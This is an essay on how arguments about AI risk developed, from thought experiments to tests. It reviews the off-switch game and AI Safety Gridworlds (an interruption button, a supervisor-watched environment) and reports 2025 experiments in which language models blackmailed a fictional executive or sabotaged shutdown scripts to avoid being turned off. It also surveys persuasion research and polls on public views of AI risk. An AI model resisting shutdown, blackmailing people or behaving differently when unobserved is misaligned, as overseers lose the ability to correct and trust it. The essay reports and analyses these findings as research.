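"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not list the intelligence explosion or instrumental convergence among its problems, and it mentions the off switch in a parenthesis, as "an interesting problem in its own right". A milder version of the machine that gathers resources appears as a robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Its designers would prefer that it not be in a position to damage the electronics, even if it never intends to use the water.

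"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses penalizing a robot for its potential to influence its surroundings, using a measure called empowerment. This is roughly the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about the later state of its surroundings. The paper then gives two cases in which the measure fails. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. An agent gets the maximum score if someone in the room writes down everything it does, even if its actions have little other effect. Omohundro's lectures had not offered a definition this specific for audiences to criticize.

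"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot as imaginary as the chess robot in "The Basic AI Drives", but it suggests experiments for each problem. One uses a simulated room in which the vases change places every time, to test whether an agent can learn to avoid breaking things without being told. The paper also cites a few real cases, including an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to design a timekeeping circuit but produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. It makes much more cautious claims about disaster, noting only that the risk of larger accidents is "more difficult to gauge".

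Other researchers took up the list quickly. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called it a "milestone" in setting concrete research objectives. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) introduces it as a "landmark paper", and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the example of the robot and its mop. The line of research named after the first problem includes *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), which also cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

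Factors other than style may explain the reception of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came from researchers at leading laboratories and appeared three months after AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go. The paper also gave researchers problems they could work on. A graduate student can write a paper about vases in a simulated room, but it is hard to see what experiment the same student could have run on the paperclip maximizer in 2003. MIRI was moving in the same direction, and its *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* described an agenda for systems resembling present-day machine learning. The new vocabulary did not spread very far, however. In a survey of 111 AI experts reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 58% had at most heard of "scalable oversight", compared with 63% for "instrumental convergence".

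### The off switch as a game

Instrumental convergence also became testable. Omohundro had claimed in 2008 that a sufficiently advanced chess robot would resist being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues observed that the debate about this had relied largely on "informal arguments", and set out to find when the claim holds.

Their game has one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*, which may be negative. It moves first and has three options:

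1. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of *U*.
2. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, for a payoff of *U*, or presses the off switch, for a payoff of 0.

The robot's aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of

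0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If the human knows what the action is worth and always decides correctly, waiting has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. The human's decision is useful information, and disabling the switch would throw it away.

The result depends on how uncertain the robot is and how competent the human is. If the human decides correctly only half the time, waiting is worth 1, and the robot should act at once. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human, and loses by waiting for anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch.

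So Omohundro's claim became conditional. An agent that takes its objective for granted has a reason to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational, but enough uncertainty about the objective can remove that reason. This version is more precise and suggests a remedy. But the game assumes a robot whose goal is the human's good, and the orthogonality thesis was a warning that a machine might not have that goal. The game also reduces a long relationship between people and machines to one decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called the game "an abstract model", like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

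Stating the claims precisely also changed how people disagreed with them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that the original game's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors are usually unrealistic, and gives a more general result in which the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds an earlier reformulation artificial and proposes another. Unlike the shouting at Omohundro's lectures, these objections concern particular assumptions that anyone can inspect and replace.

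### A button in a grid

Researchers next put the claims into programs they could run and watch. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind presented a set of small simulated worlds, each at most ten squares by ten. In one, an agent has to walk down a corridor to a goal. A square halfway along has a 50% chance of stopping the agent until the episode ends. A button off to the side disables this interruption, but the agent has to take a longer route to reach it.

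The agent loses one point per step and gains 50 at the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Suppose the direct route takes 7 steps and the detour by the button takes 13. An agent that ignores the button gets 43 points half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −28.5. An agent that presses it gets 37 points every time. The designers still want it to ignore the button, so they score it on a second measure that it cannot see.

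Leike and colleagues tried two learning programs of the day, A2C and Rainbow, on all the worlds. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did badly on the hidden measure wherever it differed from the reward. The researchers had expected this, since neither program contained anything to deal with the problem. The result is weak evidence of danger, because the designers had put a button that gave reward in the grid and the programs found it.

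Omohundro made his claim about AI systems "of any design", but among simple learning agents, design strongly affects whether an agent has a reason to avoid interruption. Leike and colleagues described earlier work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who studied interruptions that override an agent's action instead of holding it in place. Under that arrangement, Q-learning, a common learning method, gives an agent no reason to avoid interruption, because it learns the value of the best available action, regardless of who chose the last one. A related method, Sarsa, learns from the actions the agent actually takes, including interruptions, and lacks this property unless someone modifies it.

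Another environment in "AI Safety Gridworlds" makes a version of Bostrom's treacherous turn testable. The agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, and the environment tests whether it behaves the same way when unobserved. Leike and colleagues pointed to a real scandal in which diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* was meant to "contribute to the concreteness of the discussion", but it described its own worlds as "highly abstract and not always intuitive". The worlds were concrete in that anyone could download them and score an agent, but they were still abstract because the agent had no concept of a switch. The paper left out some problems, including scalable oversight, because they were hard to represent on a grid. Researchers who want measurable results will tend to avoid problems like these.

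### Language models and the off switch

By 2025, researchers could test how AI systems responded to reading about their own replacement. For *Agentic Misalignment*, published that June, Anthropic gave 16 language models control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known version of the test, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Newspapers reported the results widely.

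Palisade Research ran a simpler test the same year. It gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 7.

These systems were far more general than an agent in a grid, and nobody had given them a button that increased their reward. Testing them comes much closer to the case of Omohundro's chess robot. But Omohundro argued that a machine would resist being turned off because it couldn't then achieve its goal, and the experiments don't establish that the models resisted for that reason. Some models in Anthropic's tests turned to blackmail even when the replacement didn't threaten their assigned goal. They may have been imitating stories about people and machines in the same position. Senthooran Rajamanoharan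 and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined Palisade's test and found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths. Confusion explains that result at least as well as self-preservation does.

Each restatement after the lecture in Memphis made the claim narrower and easier to check. By 2025, a skeptic could change a sentence in the instructions and run the test again, rather than only argue with Omohundro as in 2008. But skeptics still could not observe the "sufficiently advanced" machine that the original claim was about.

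### Steinhardt's case for keeping thought experiments

That gap led Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 list, to defend the older method. In January 2022, he began a series of blog posts, *More is different for AI*, by contrasting two approaches to the risks of machine learning. People who take the engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. Those who take the philosophy approach start from very advanced systems and accept thought experiments, such as the paperclip maximizer, that don't match any existing system. Steinhardt wrote that committed engineers tend to find the philosophers "fundamentally confused and ungrounded", while committed philosophers consider most engineering work misguided or irrelevant. He estimated the typical machine-learning researcher's sympathy for philosophy at about 0%.

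Steinhardt had started on the engineering side, but the history of the field changed his view, because larger quantities had repeatedly produced new kinds of behaviour. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* gives machine learning itself as an example. Researchers had discussed it since the 1950s, but it became a dominant approach only in the 1980s and 1990s, once computers could store enough data. If growth keeps bringing surprises, current systems are a poor guide to future ones, and engineers who take this history seriously should look for other guides as well. *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) proposes asking how an ideal optimizer would behave, alongside comparisons with humans and current systems.

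This is close to what Yudkowsky told Steinhardt in 2013, when Steinhardt doubted that superintelligence would bring fundamentally different problems from those that any working AI must already handle. One reader objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for sudden changes came from engineering, and that he had not shown that philosophers were any better at predicting them. Steinhardt replied that each approach had its own strengths. He thought the field's usual mix was 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and would have preferred something closer to half and half.

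The objection is a good one, because a thought experiment can suggest what behavior to look for in a system that doesn't exist yet but can't show how likely that behavior is. Still, someone had to think of a machine resisting its off switch before anyone could build a gridworld with a button to test for it, and Omohundro did so when there was no system to test.

### A dated forecast and a book of parables

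Few people outside the field read about gridworlds, but two works from 2025 addressed a much larger audience through stories. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, which narrates the arrival of superintelligence almost month by month. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, until its staff can no longer trust the system they have built. The reader then chooses between an ending in which the company races on and the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, and one in which the company slows down and humanity survives.

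Yudkowsky's warning about burdensome details applies here, since the chance that every event happens on schedule is close to nil. The authors knew this, and some of them expected the actual developments to take longer. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, still recommended the scenario, saying that although nobody can predict the future, such writing helps people notice important questions. Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told *The New York Times* that the forecast did not seem to rest on scientific evidence.

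The most detailed criticism came from a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, who examined the mathematical model behind the dates in *AI 2027*. He argued that the choice of growth curve determined much of the result, and he was less bothered by the story than by readers who made life decisions based on the model. Karnofsky's old charge of vagueness did not apply to *AI 2027*, which gave critics equations to check and dates to compare with events.

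*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published in September 2025, gives no date for the catastrophe it predicts. They argued that it can be easier to predict where a process ends than how it gets there, as with an ice cube in hot water. The chapters open with parables and most of the rest is general argument, but the middle of the book tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes its makers. Yudkowsky and Soares presented the story as one of many possible illustrations. This spared them the charge of false precision but left readers with less to check.

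Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book's style. David Shariatmadari, in *The Guardian*, found it clear even where it became technical, however hard its conclusion was to accept. Stephen Marche, in *The New York Times*, couldn't stand the parables and digressions, and compared reading it to being shut in a room with tiresome students. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, took the danger from AI seriously but thought that some of the examples didn't quite make sense and that the case had barely been updated since the early days. A change of style might have met Marche's complaint, but it would not have met Collier's. The case does not depend on the parables. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that Soares summarized it in about 13 minutes at Harvard in March 2026.

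## What research on language and risk predicts

Psychologists can test the effect of wording by rephrasing a claim without changing its meaning, but nobody did this with the early arguments about AI. Some of psychologists' best-known findings suggest that abstract warnings would fail, but several of those effects shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments with more people. Nearly all of the research is also about subjects other than AI, such as trivia, famine or sea levels.

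### Verbs and technical terms

In 2010, the psychologists Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke gave 46 students in Basel a list of 52 obscure statements and asked how likely each was to be true. Each statement had a concrete version and an abstract one. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons give an English example in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*. The concrete version was "The Roe River flows into the Missouri River", while the abstract one called the Roe "a tributary of" the Missouri. Both versions state the same fact, but readers can picture a river flowing more easily than a river being a tributary.

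The students rated the concrete versions as more likely to be true. The gap between a student's average ratings for concrete and abstract statements had a mean of 0.48 standard deviations, or about half the typical spread in that gap from student to student. With so few students, the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.19 to 0.78 standard deviations.

In 2019, Henderson and colleagues reported that they had repeated the experiment with about five times as many people and with advice from Hansen, and had found no clear evidence that concrete statements seem truer than abstract ones. The original result had seemed to put sentences such as Bostrom's "Suppose that an agent has some final goal", which describes nothing anyone can picture, at a disadvantage. On a six-point scale, 246 students in Britain and the United States gave the concrete statements an average of 3.57 and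 the abstract ones 3.54. The effect was 0.08 standard deviations among the students and 0.11 among 220 people tested online, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The online result was less decisive, favouring no effect over the original effect by only about two to one. FORRT's *Truth From Language and Truth From Fit*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists no other attempt.

So the choice of verb probably matters little. The experiment didn't test whether giving an example helps, because both versions of each statement contained the same fact. The students also had no reason to care where the Roe River goes.

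Technical terms seem to do more harm. In *Jargon as a Barrier to Effective Science Communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) had 650 adults read short passages about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the printing of living tissue. Some people read about a robot's "motion scaling and tremor reduction", while others read that its movements were more precise and less shaky. Those who got the jargon found the passages harder to process, which made them more resistant to the message and less willing to support the technology. In *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, Shulman, Dixon and colleagues (2020) found that jargon also made the same participants feel that science was less for people like them. Some readers could see a definition by moving the cursor over a term, but this didn't help, which suggests that the forty-page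 glossary in *Creating Friendly AI* may not have helped its readers either.

The effect of jargon on a warning is less clear, because the passages described the technologies favourably and the people who read the jargon thought them riskier. These readers may have resisted the favourable message, in which case jargon in a warning should leave readers less worried. Or the hard words may have made the technologies seem strange and dangerous, in which case jargon could make a warning more frightening. Bryan Caplan's reply to the "jargony" summary of the orthogonality thesis fits neither explanation well, since the jargon left him unsure whether he agreed.

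### How far away a danger feels

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed construal level theory, which links abstract thinking to psychological distance, meaning how remote something feels in time, place, likelihood or relevance to oneself. In one of their experiments, people who imagined reading a science-fiction book the next day tended to think of it as flipping pages, while those who imagined reading it a year later tended to think of it as broadening their horizons. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015) combined 267 experiments in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* and found a medium-sized effect, conventionally about half a standard deviation.

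In 2008, superintelligence was distant in all of these ways. It seemed decades away, tied to no particular place, unlikely to most people who had heard of it, and irrelevant to their jobs. According to the theory, readers would have thought about it in general terms however an author described it, and doing so would have made it feel even more distant.

But the theory also suggests that an abstract style might help an argument about the future of humanity, because people who think abstractly give more weight to why something matters and less to practical difficulties. Hansen and Wänke found signs that abstract language suits distant subjects. When they printed statements over a photograph of a landscape, readers found concrete statements truer in the foreground and abstract ones truer in the background. If that were a general rule, an abstract style would suit writing about a machine that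 people didn't expect for fifty years.

Henderson and colleagues tested a version of this idea by pairing some of the original statements about faraway places with new ones about nearby places. British participants, for example, rated a statement about bridges in Hamburg and one about surveillance cameras in London. Concrete wording made almost no difference to how true either kind of statement seemed, so there is little reason to think that abstract warnings benefited from a fit between their wording and a distant subject.

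Risk communicators have usually taken simpler advice from the theory, which is to make the danger feel closer. Climate researchers have tested this repeatedly. Mildenberger, Lubell and Hummel (2019), in *Personalized Risk Messaging Can Reduce Climate Concerns*, showed residents of the San Francisco Bay Area how sea-level rise would affect their own areas. The information sometimes reduced concern about rising seas among people who believed that climate change was happening, and it did not make residents more willing to pay for protection. One possible reason is that a flood map shows many people that their own street will not flood. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, write that reducing psychological distance had inconsistent effects on attitudes and behaviour across earlier experiments.

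A detailed AI scenario could reassure readers in the same way. Someone who reads that an AI will escape from a particular kind of laboratory may conclude that better security at those laboratories would end the danger.

### One child or three million

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known experiments on why numbers fail to move people. The researchers paid people at a Pennsylvania university five dollars to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. One version of the letter listed facts about hunger in Africa, including food shortages that affected more than three million children in Malawi. The other had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali.

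In the first study, with 121 people, those who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83 and those who read the statistics gave $1.17. Some participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. They gave Rokia only $1.36, and gave no more to the statistical victims than participants who hadn't read the lesson. Whether people read about Rokia or the statistics accounted for about 6% of the variation in gifts, after controlling for the lesson.

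Two later studies suggested that careful thought itself reduces sympathy. In one, with 159 people, those who read only Rokia's story gave an average of $2.38, while those whose letter also included the statistics gave $1.43. In the other, some of the 165 participants did five arithmetic problems before reading the letter, and others wrote down their feelings about words such as "baby". The arithmetic group gave Rokia an average of $1.19, and the feelings group gave $2.34. Neither exercise affected gifts to the statistical victims.

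If this held for AI, it would explain a good deal. The early arguments had no individual victim like Rokia, because the danger was to everyone, and they asked readers to reason carefully, which seemed to reduce sympathy. But readers of the letter had little reason to doubt that children in Malawi were hungry, while readers of Bostrom and Yudkowsky mostly doubted that the danger was real. Naming a victim does little to resolve that doubt.

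The identifiable victim effect is now in serious doubt. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the first and third studies with about a thousand people and found no effect. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, the choice of victim explained between 0% and 0.3% of the variation in donations. The obvious objection is that Maier and colleagues asked about hypothetical donations, whereas people in Pennsylvania were giving up money they had just earned.

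Other evidence makes that objection less convincing. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley of 41 results from 22 experiments found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. In the largest experiment, with 12,802 people, it was 0.004. When Maier and colleagues corrected the pooled results for journals' preference for positive findings, the correlation fell to about 0.002. A separate replication with 1,835 Americans found that imaginary donations did not depend on whether the sick children had names and faces, or whether there was one child or eight. According to UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, the effect also failed in field experiments.

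Even if focusing on a single victim does increase donations, it may not increase support for policies. In studies of donations, appeals about one victim have generally worked better than statistics, but studies of policy support have tended to find the opposite. A writer who wants a government to regulate AI may therefore do better with a well-chosen statistic than with a photograph of one victim.

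### The trouble with vividness

Rokia's photograph is one way to make a message vivid. Psychologists usually follow Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross in calling information vivid if it is emotionally interesting, easy to picture and close in time or space. The paperclip maximizer is easy to picture, but it is neither emotionally interesting nor close in time or space.

In 1982, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory work and concluded that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all". But a later review, Blondé and Girandola's *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (2016), combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that vivid messages changed attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than plain ones, and intentions by 0.39 more. One of the experiments came close to testing style alone by comparing concrete words with abstract ones in 377 students.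 It found an effect of 0.33 on attitudes, much larger than any in the river experiment's replications.

These averages are probably too high, because Blondé and Girandola left out studies that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages behind it, and 30 papers were missing either the full text or the necessary data. The results they included range from 1.52 among 53 passers-by to −0.02 among 142 French students. Vividness can also make a message less persuasive. In one experiment, people who heard a concrete version of a recorded editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version, possibly because the colourful material distracted them from the argument.

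An experiment by Rebecca Collins, Taylor and colleagues (1988) may explain why people still believe vivid messages are more persuasive, despite the mixed evidence. Participants expected vivid messages to persuade other people more than plain ones, but the vivid messages did not change their own attitudes any more than the plain ones did. This is a reason to be careful with advice about AI risk writing that is based on what communicators feel should work, including the advice to avoid thought experiments.

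The disappointing results for vividness are typical of choices about how to write a message. Across 1,149 studies of 30 ways to vary a message, the better option typically had an advantage equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The option that was better on average could easily do worse in the next study.

### Stories about one's own life

The Rokia letter and the river statements were the same for every reader. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested a more ambitious kind of concrete communication in two experiments, in which people wrote about a disaster in their own lives with help from an AI system.

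Their program, the As-If Machine, works in four steps:

1. The participant answers questions about their circumstances.
2. A language model writes an opening in which the disaster reaches that person.
3. The program works out how the disaster might affect them and plans a plot.
4. The participant continues the story. When they pause, the program suggests a few words, which they can accept or ignore.

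Ashkinaze and colleagues stopped the program from telling people what they felt because early users objected to it. In the final experiments, the program mostly supplied causes and settings, such as streets and kitchens, leaving participants to express their own worry. Participants accepted 4,068 of its 23,496 suggestions.

The first experiment, with 1,007 participants, was about cuts to American science funding. One group spent about six minutes writing about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut the grants that train specialists. A second group read a story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. A third used the same program as the first group to write about something irrelevant, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours. Everyone then answered questions about how close the issue felt and their views on science,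 including what share of federal spending should go to medical research.

The second experiment used the same design, with 894 participants and a cyberattack on satellites as its subject. Its comparison story came from a NATO workshop. The policy questions covered how important satellite security is, how much to spend on it, and whether participants would vote against a politician who wanted to cut its funding.

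The table shows how far the people who wrote about the disaster scored above each of the other groups, in standard deviations.

| | Closeness, compared with reading a story | Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | Policy views, compared with reading a story | Policy views, compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
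| Satellite security | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

If participants' answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.36 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 64th percentile. A rise of 0.16 would move them to the 56th, and a rise of 0.54 to the 71st. So the program made both dangers feel closer by about the same amount, but it changed opinions about satellites far more than about science.

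The stories about the girl and the cyberattack were also concrete, so these comparisons are not between concrete and abstract writing. Subtracting one column from another gives a rough estimate of an ordinary concrete story's effect. Compared with unrelated writing, such a story raised closeness, the feeling that the issue concerned the reader, by about 0.44 standard deviations for science and 0.52 for satellites. It changed policy views by only about −0.06 and 0.13.

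Ashkinaze and colleagues think the two topics differed because people already had firmer opinions about science funding. News outlets had covered it about 30 times as much as satellite security over the previous two years, and political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in views on it, against 0.7% for satellites. People who knew little about science funding also responded more. Compared with readers of the cancer story, their closeness rose by 0.55 and their policy views by 0.32, against 0.16 and practically zero among better-informed people. This explanation is plausible, but the experimenters did not control how firm anyone's opinions were, and they changed the questions between the two studies.

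Participants' comments show that specific details can make a story harder to believe. In the science experiment, the 14-month wait was both the second most common subject of praise and the second most common complaint. It helped some people imagine the problem, but others refused to believe that anyone with cancer would wait so long. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible, and one participant found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yudkowsky had warned that each added detail makes a story less probable, and these readers seem to have noticed this, at least when a detail struck them as wrong.

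A second problem was that some people became absorbed in their own troubles and lost sight of the policy. About 13% of the complaints about the science version were of this kind. A story about one patient's long wait doesn't explain why a training grant matters. Similarly, a story about someone who lost their job to AI may not explain why anyone should regulate AI companies.

Neither experiment was about a risk from AI. Science funding and satellites are familiar parts of public life, and a person could survive either danger and write about it afterwards, which is not true of extinction. Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked their questions immediately after the task, so nobody knows whether the feeling of closeness lasted even a day.

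### Predictions for messages about AI

If AI resembles these other subjects, replacing abstract words with concrete ones while keeping the claim the same should change belief by at most 0.2 standard deviations, and probably by less. A message test would need about 400 people per version to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,600 per version to detect 0.1. Small experiments that report large effects of wording are therefore suspect, as the Basel experiment turned out to be.

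Jargon should lead more people to give up on understanding a message than to disagree with it. A message that uses the term "instrumental convergence", even with a definition, should produce more "don't know" answers than one about a machine that won't let anyone switch it off.

A realistic scenario should have a larger effect than a change of wording, but mainly on attention. People would probably rate the danger as closer and easier to imagine, perhaps by a third to a half of a standard deviation, while their views on regulation would hardly change. A concrete message might also change policy views on questions that few people have thought about, such as whether governments should require AI companies to report failed shutdown tests.

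Detailed scenarios should also attract complaints about their details, and more complaints when the outcome is worse. A story in which an AI causes a blackout should seem more believable than an equally detailed story in which it kills everyone. If so, a concrete style helps less when the conclusion is more extreme.

The effects should be largest among people who know least about AI. Style is therefore more likely to explain the public's reaction than the cool response of AI researchers, who knew the subject well and already had opinions about it. It is also harder to judge the past by testing messages now, because most of the public had no settled view of AI risk in 2008, much as people in 2026 had none about satellite security. A concrete message might have changed more minds then than it does today.

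## What happens when the arguments are tested on the public

Most people who read or hear an argument that AI could end humanity do not change their answers about the risk. Those who do mostly become more worried, though usually not by much. Researchers have tested this with articles, lectures, headlines and single sentences. The main message tests vary the article, tone, subject or wording rather than comparing an abstract version of the argument with a concrete one, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effect of abstraction.

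### Articles, arguments and a lecture

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns for awareness of such risks, tested seven news items in April 2023. It recruited 350 Americans, 50 for each item, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Before and after reading or watching their item, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction and rated their concern from 0 to 10. Both averages rose for every item.

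| Item | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (percentage points) | Rise in concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time* article by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNBC video with Gary Marcus, a professor | 9 | 1.3 |
| CNN video with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist | 9 | 1.5 |
| *The Economist* on AI "going rogue" | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video of the White House's response | about 8 | 0.7 |
| *Time* article by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |
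| Fox News article on Geoffrey Hinton's warning | about 4 | 0.9 |

Yudkowsky's article predicted that everyone on Earth would die and called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training large AI systems. Its conclusion was arguably the most extreme of the seven, yet it produced the largest rise in estimates, so an extreme conclusion does not always put ordinary readers off. The other *Time* article, which Otto Barten of the Observatory wrote with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, was much less effective.

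The gap between the two *Time* articles may be due to chance. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is plausible for guesses of this kind, the difference between two groups of 50 would have a standard error of 4 points. The observed gap of 7 points is less than twice that. The two articles also raised concern by the same amount.

The Observatory thought that trust in the outlet might explain the ranking. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox items. But the Fox video raised estimates about as much as *The Economist* did. The trusted outlets also tended to feature professors or well-known people. Because the outlet, the speaker and the argument all changed from one item to the next, the effect of style cannot be isolated.

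The study also had no comparison group, and people who answer the same question before and after reading an alarming article can easily guess which way the researchers expect their answers to move. The Existential Risk Observatory's other main measure was less leading. It asked people, without mentioning AI, to list three events that could cause human extinction. The Observatory later explained that it counted "robots" as AI but not "technology". After reading *The Economist*, 52% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up, compared with around 30% for the two Fox items. Many participants did neither, even though they had just spent a few minutes on the subject.

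Prolific participants are also not typical Americans. A commenter on *Paper summary*, a write-up of the Observatory's first round of tests, warned that they are "quite liberal and quite educated" and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

Bare arguments seem to shift people's views less than news articles do. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls from 2024 of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave a second estimate. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If the roughly 175 people who changed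 their estimates had each picked a direction by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 7% of the time.

The eleventh argument, a decoy, was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, though AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. It ranked third from last at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. They may have meant that it was a good argument about music. Even so, a high rating for a message is poor evidence that it changed anyone's mind about the danger. In one of the polls, a participant rated an argument four out of five but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

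The arguments that raised readers' estimates of the risk most were about ordinary human activity becoming dangerous through bad aims, catastrophic tools or speed. Arguments about dangerous new agents came next, including the founding authors' argument about capable machines whose goals conflict with ours. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the ranking is uncertain, but it suggests that a reader who doubts that a machine would have such goals may still accept that people will misuse it.

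An appeal to expert opinion did worst. AI Impacts found this interesting because advocates use that appeal so often. A reader of the post pointed out that the argument gave 5% as an example of the experts' estimate. Participants had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so many of them would have had to lower their answer to agree with the experts. The appeal may therefore have done badly more because the number was low than because participants didn't respect experts.

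The answer format also affected the results. People changed their estimates more often with a slider than with buttons or a text box, probably because it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice. People who chose from buttons gave lower initial estimates. Nathan Young, who worked on the survey, suspected that buttons for "under 1%" and "1 to 5%" made small answers feel more acceptable. An average rise of 1.3 points is a very small effect when the answer format can shift the results this much.

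In the first poll, AI Impacts printed counterarguments underneath each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, more participants raised their estimates than lowered them. The reversal was large, although it comes from comparing separate polls rather than randomly assigning participants within one. One reader suggested following each counterargument with a reply.

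At Harvard in March 2026, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned Soares for about 35 minutes after Soares's short talk, raising objections gathered beforehand from colleagues. One was that language models may be better placed to understand human values because they learn from human writing. Soares could answer each objection. Kestin and Soares found that, among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment still rose from about 51% to 57%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

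The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates most, by an average of 12 points, and none of them lowered theirs. People with moderate knowledge raised their estimates by 10 points, and those who knew a great deal by 3. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This fits the expectation that messages have the most effect on people who know least. Prior knowledge had no significant relationship with people's first estimates, so the well-informed did not move less simply because they had started higher and had less room to rise.

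The Harvard result is weaker evidence than it looks. Everyone had chosen to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and about half of the 180 people there did not complete both surveys. The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the argument from the pressure of being in the room with a speaker who had just made it. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the study. Respondents had to assume that companies would go on developing AI "largely unimpeded", so the survey measured their view of a world in which nobody intervenes.

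For an Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or, in the control group, no article. All three articles explained that powerful AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, but the hopeful one also described promising efforts to prevent it. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group.

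Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which limited its effect. It won the most support for a pause in AI development, but the hopeful article did slightly better at winning support for a federal agency to regulate AI. All three articles increased support for the agency, and the differences between them were not significant. One likely reason for the hopeful article's small lead is that its readers were more confident that regulation would work. The experiment used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the writing could have caused the differences. Still, it shows that what convinces people of a danger can differ from what leads them to support action against it.

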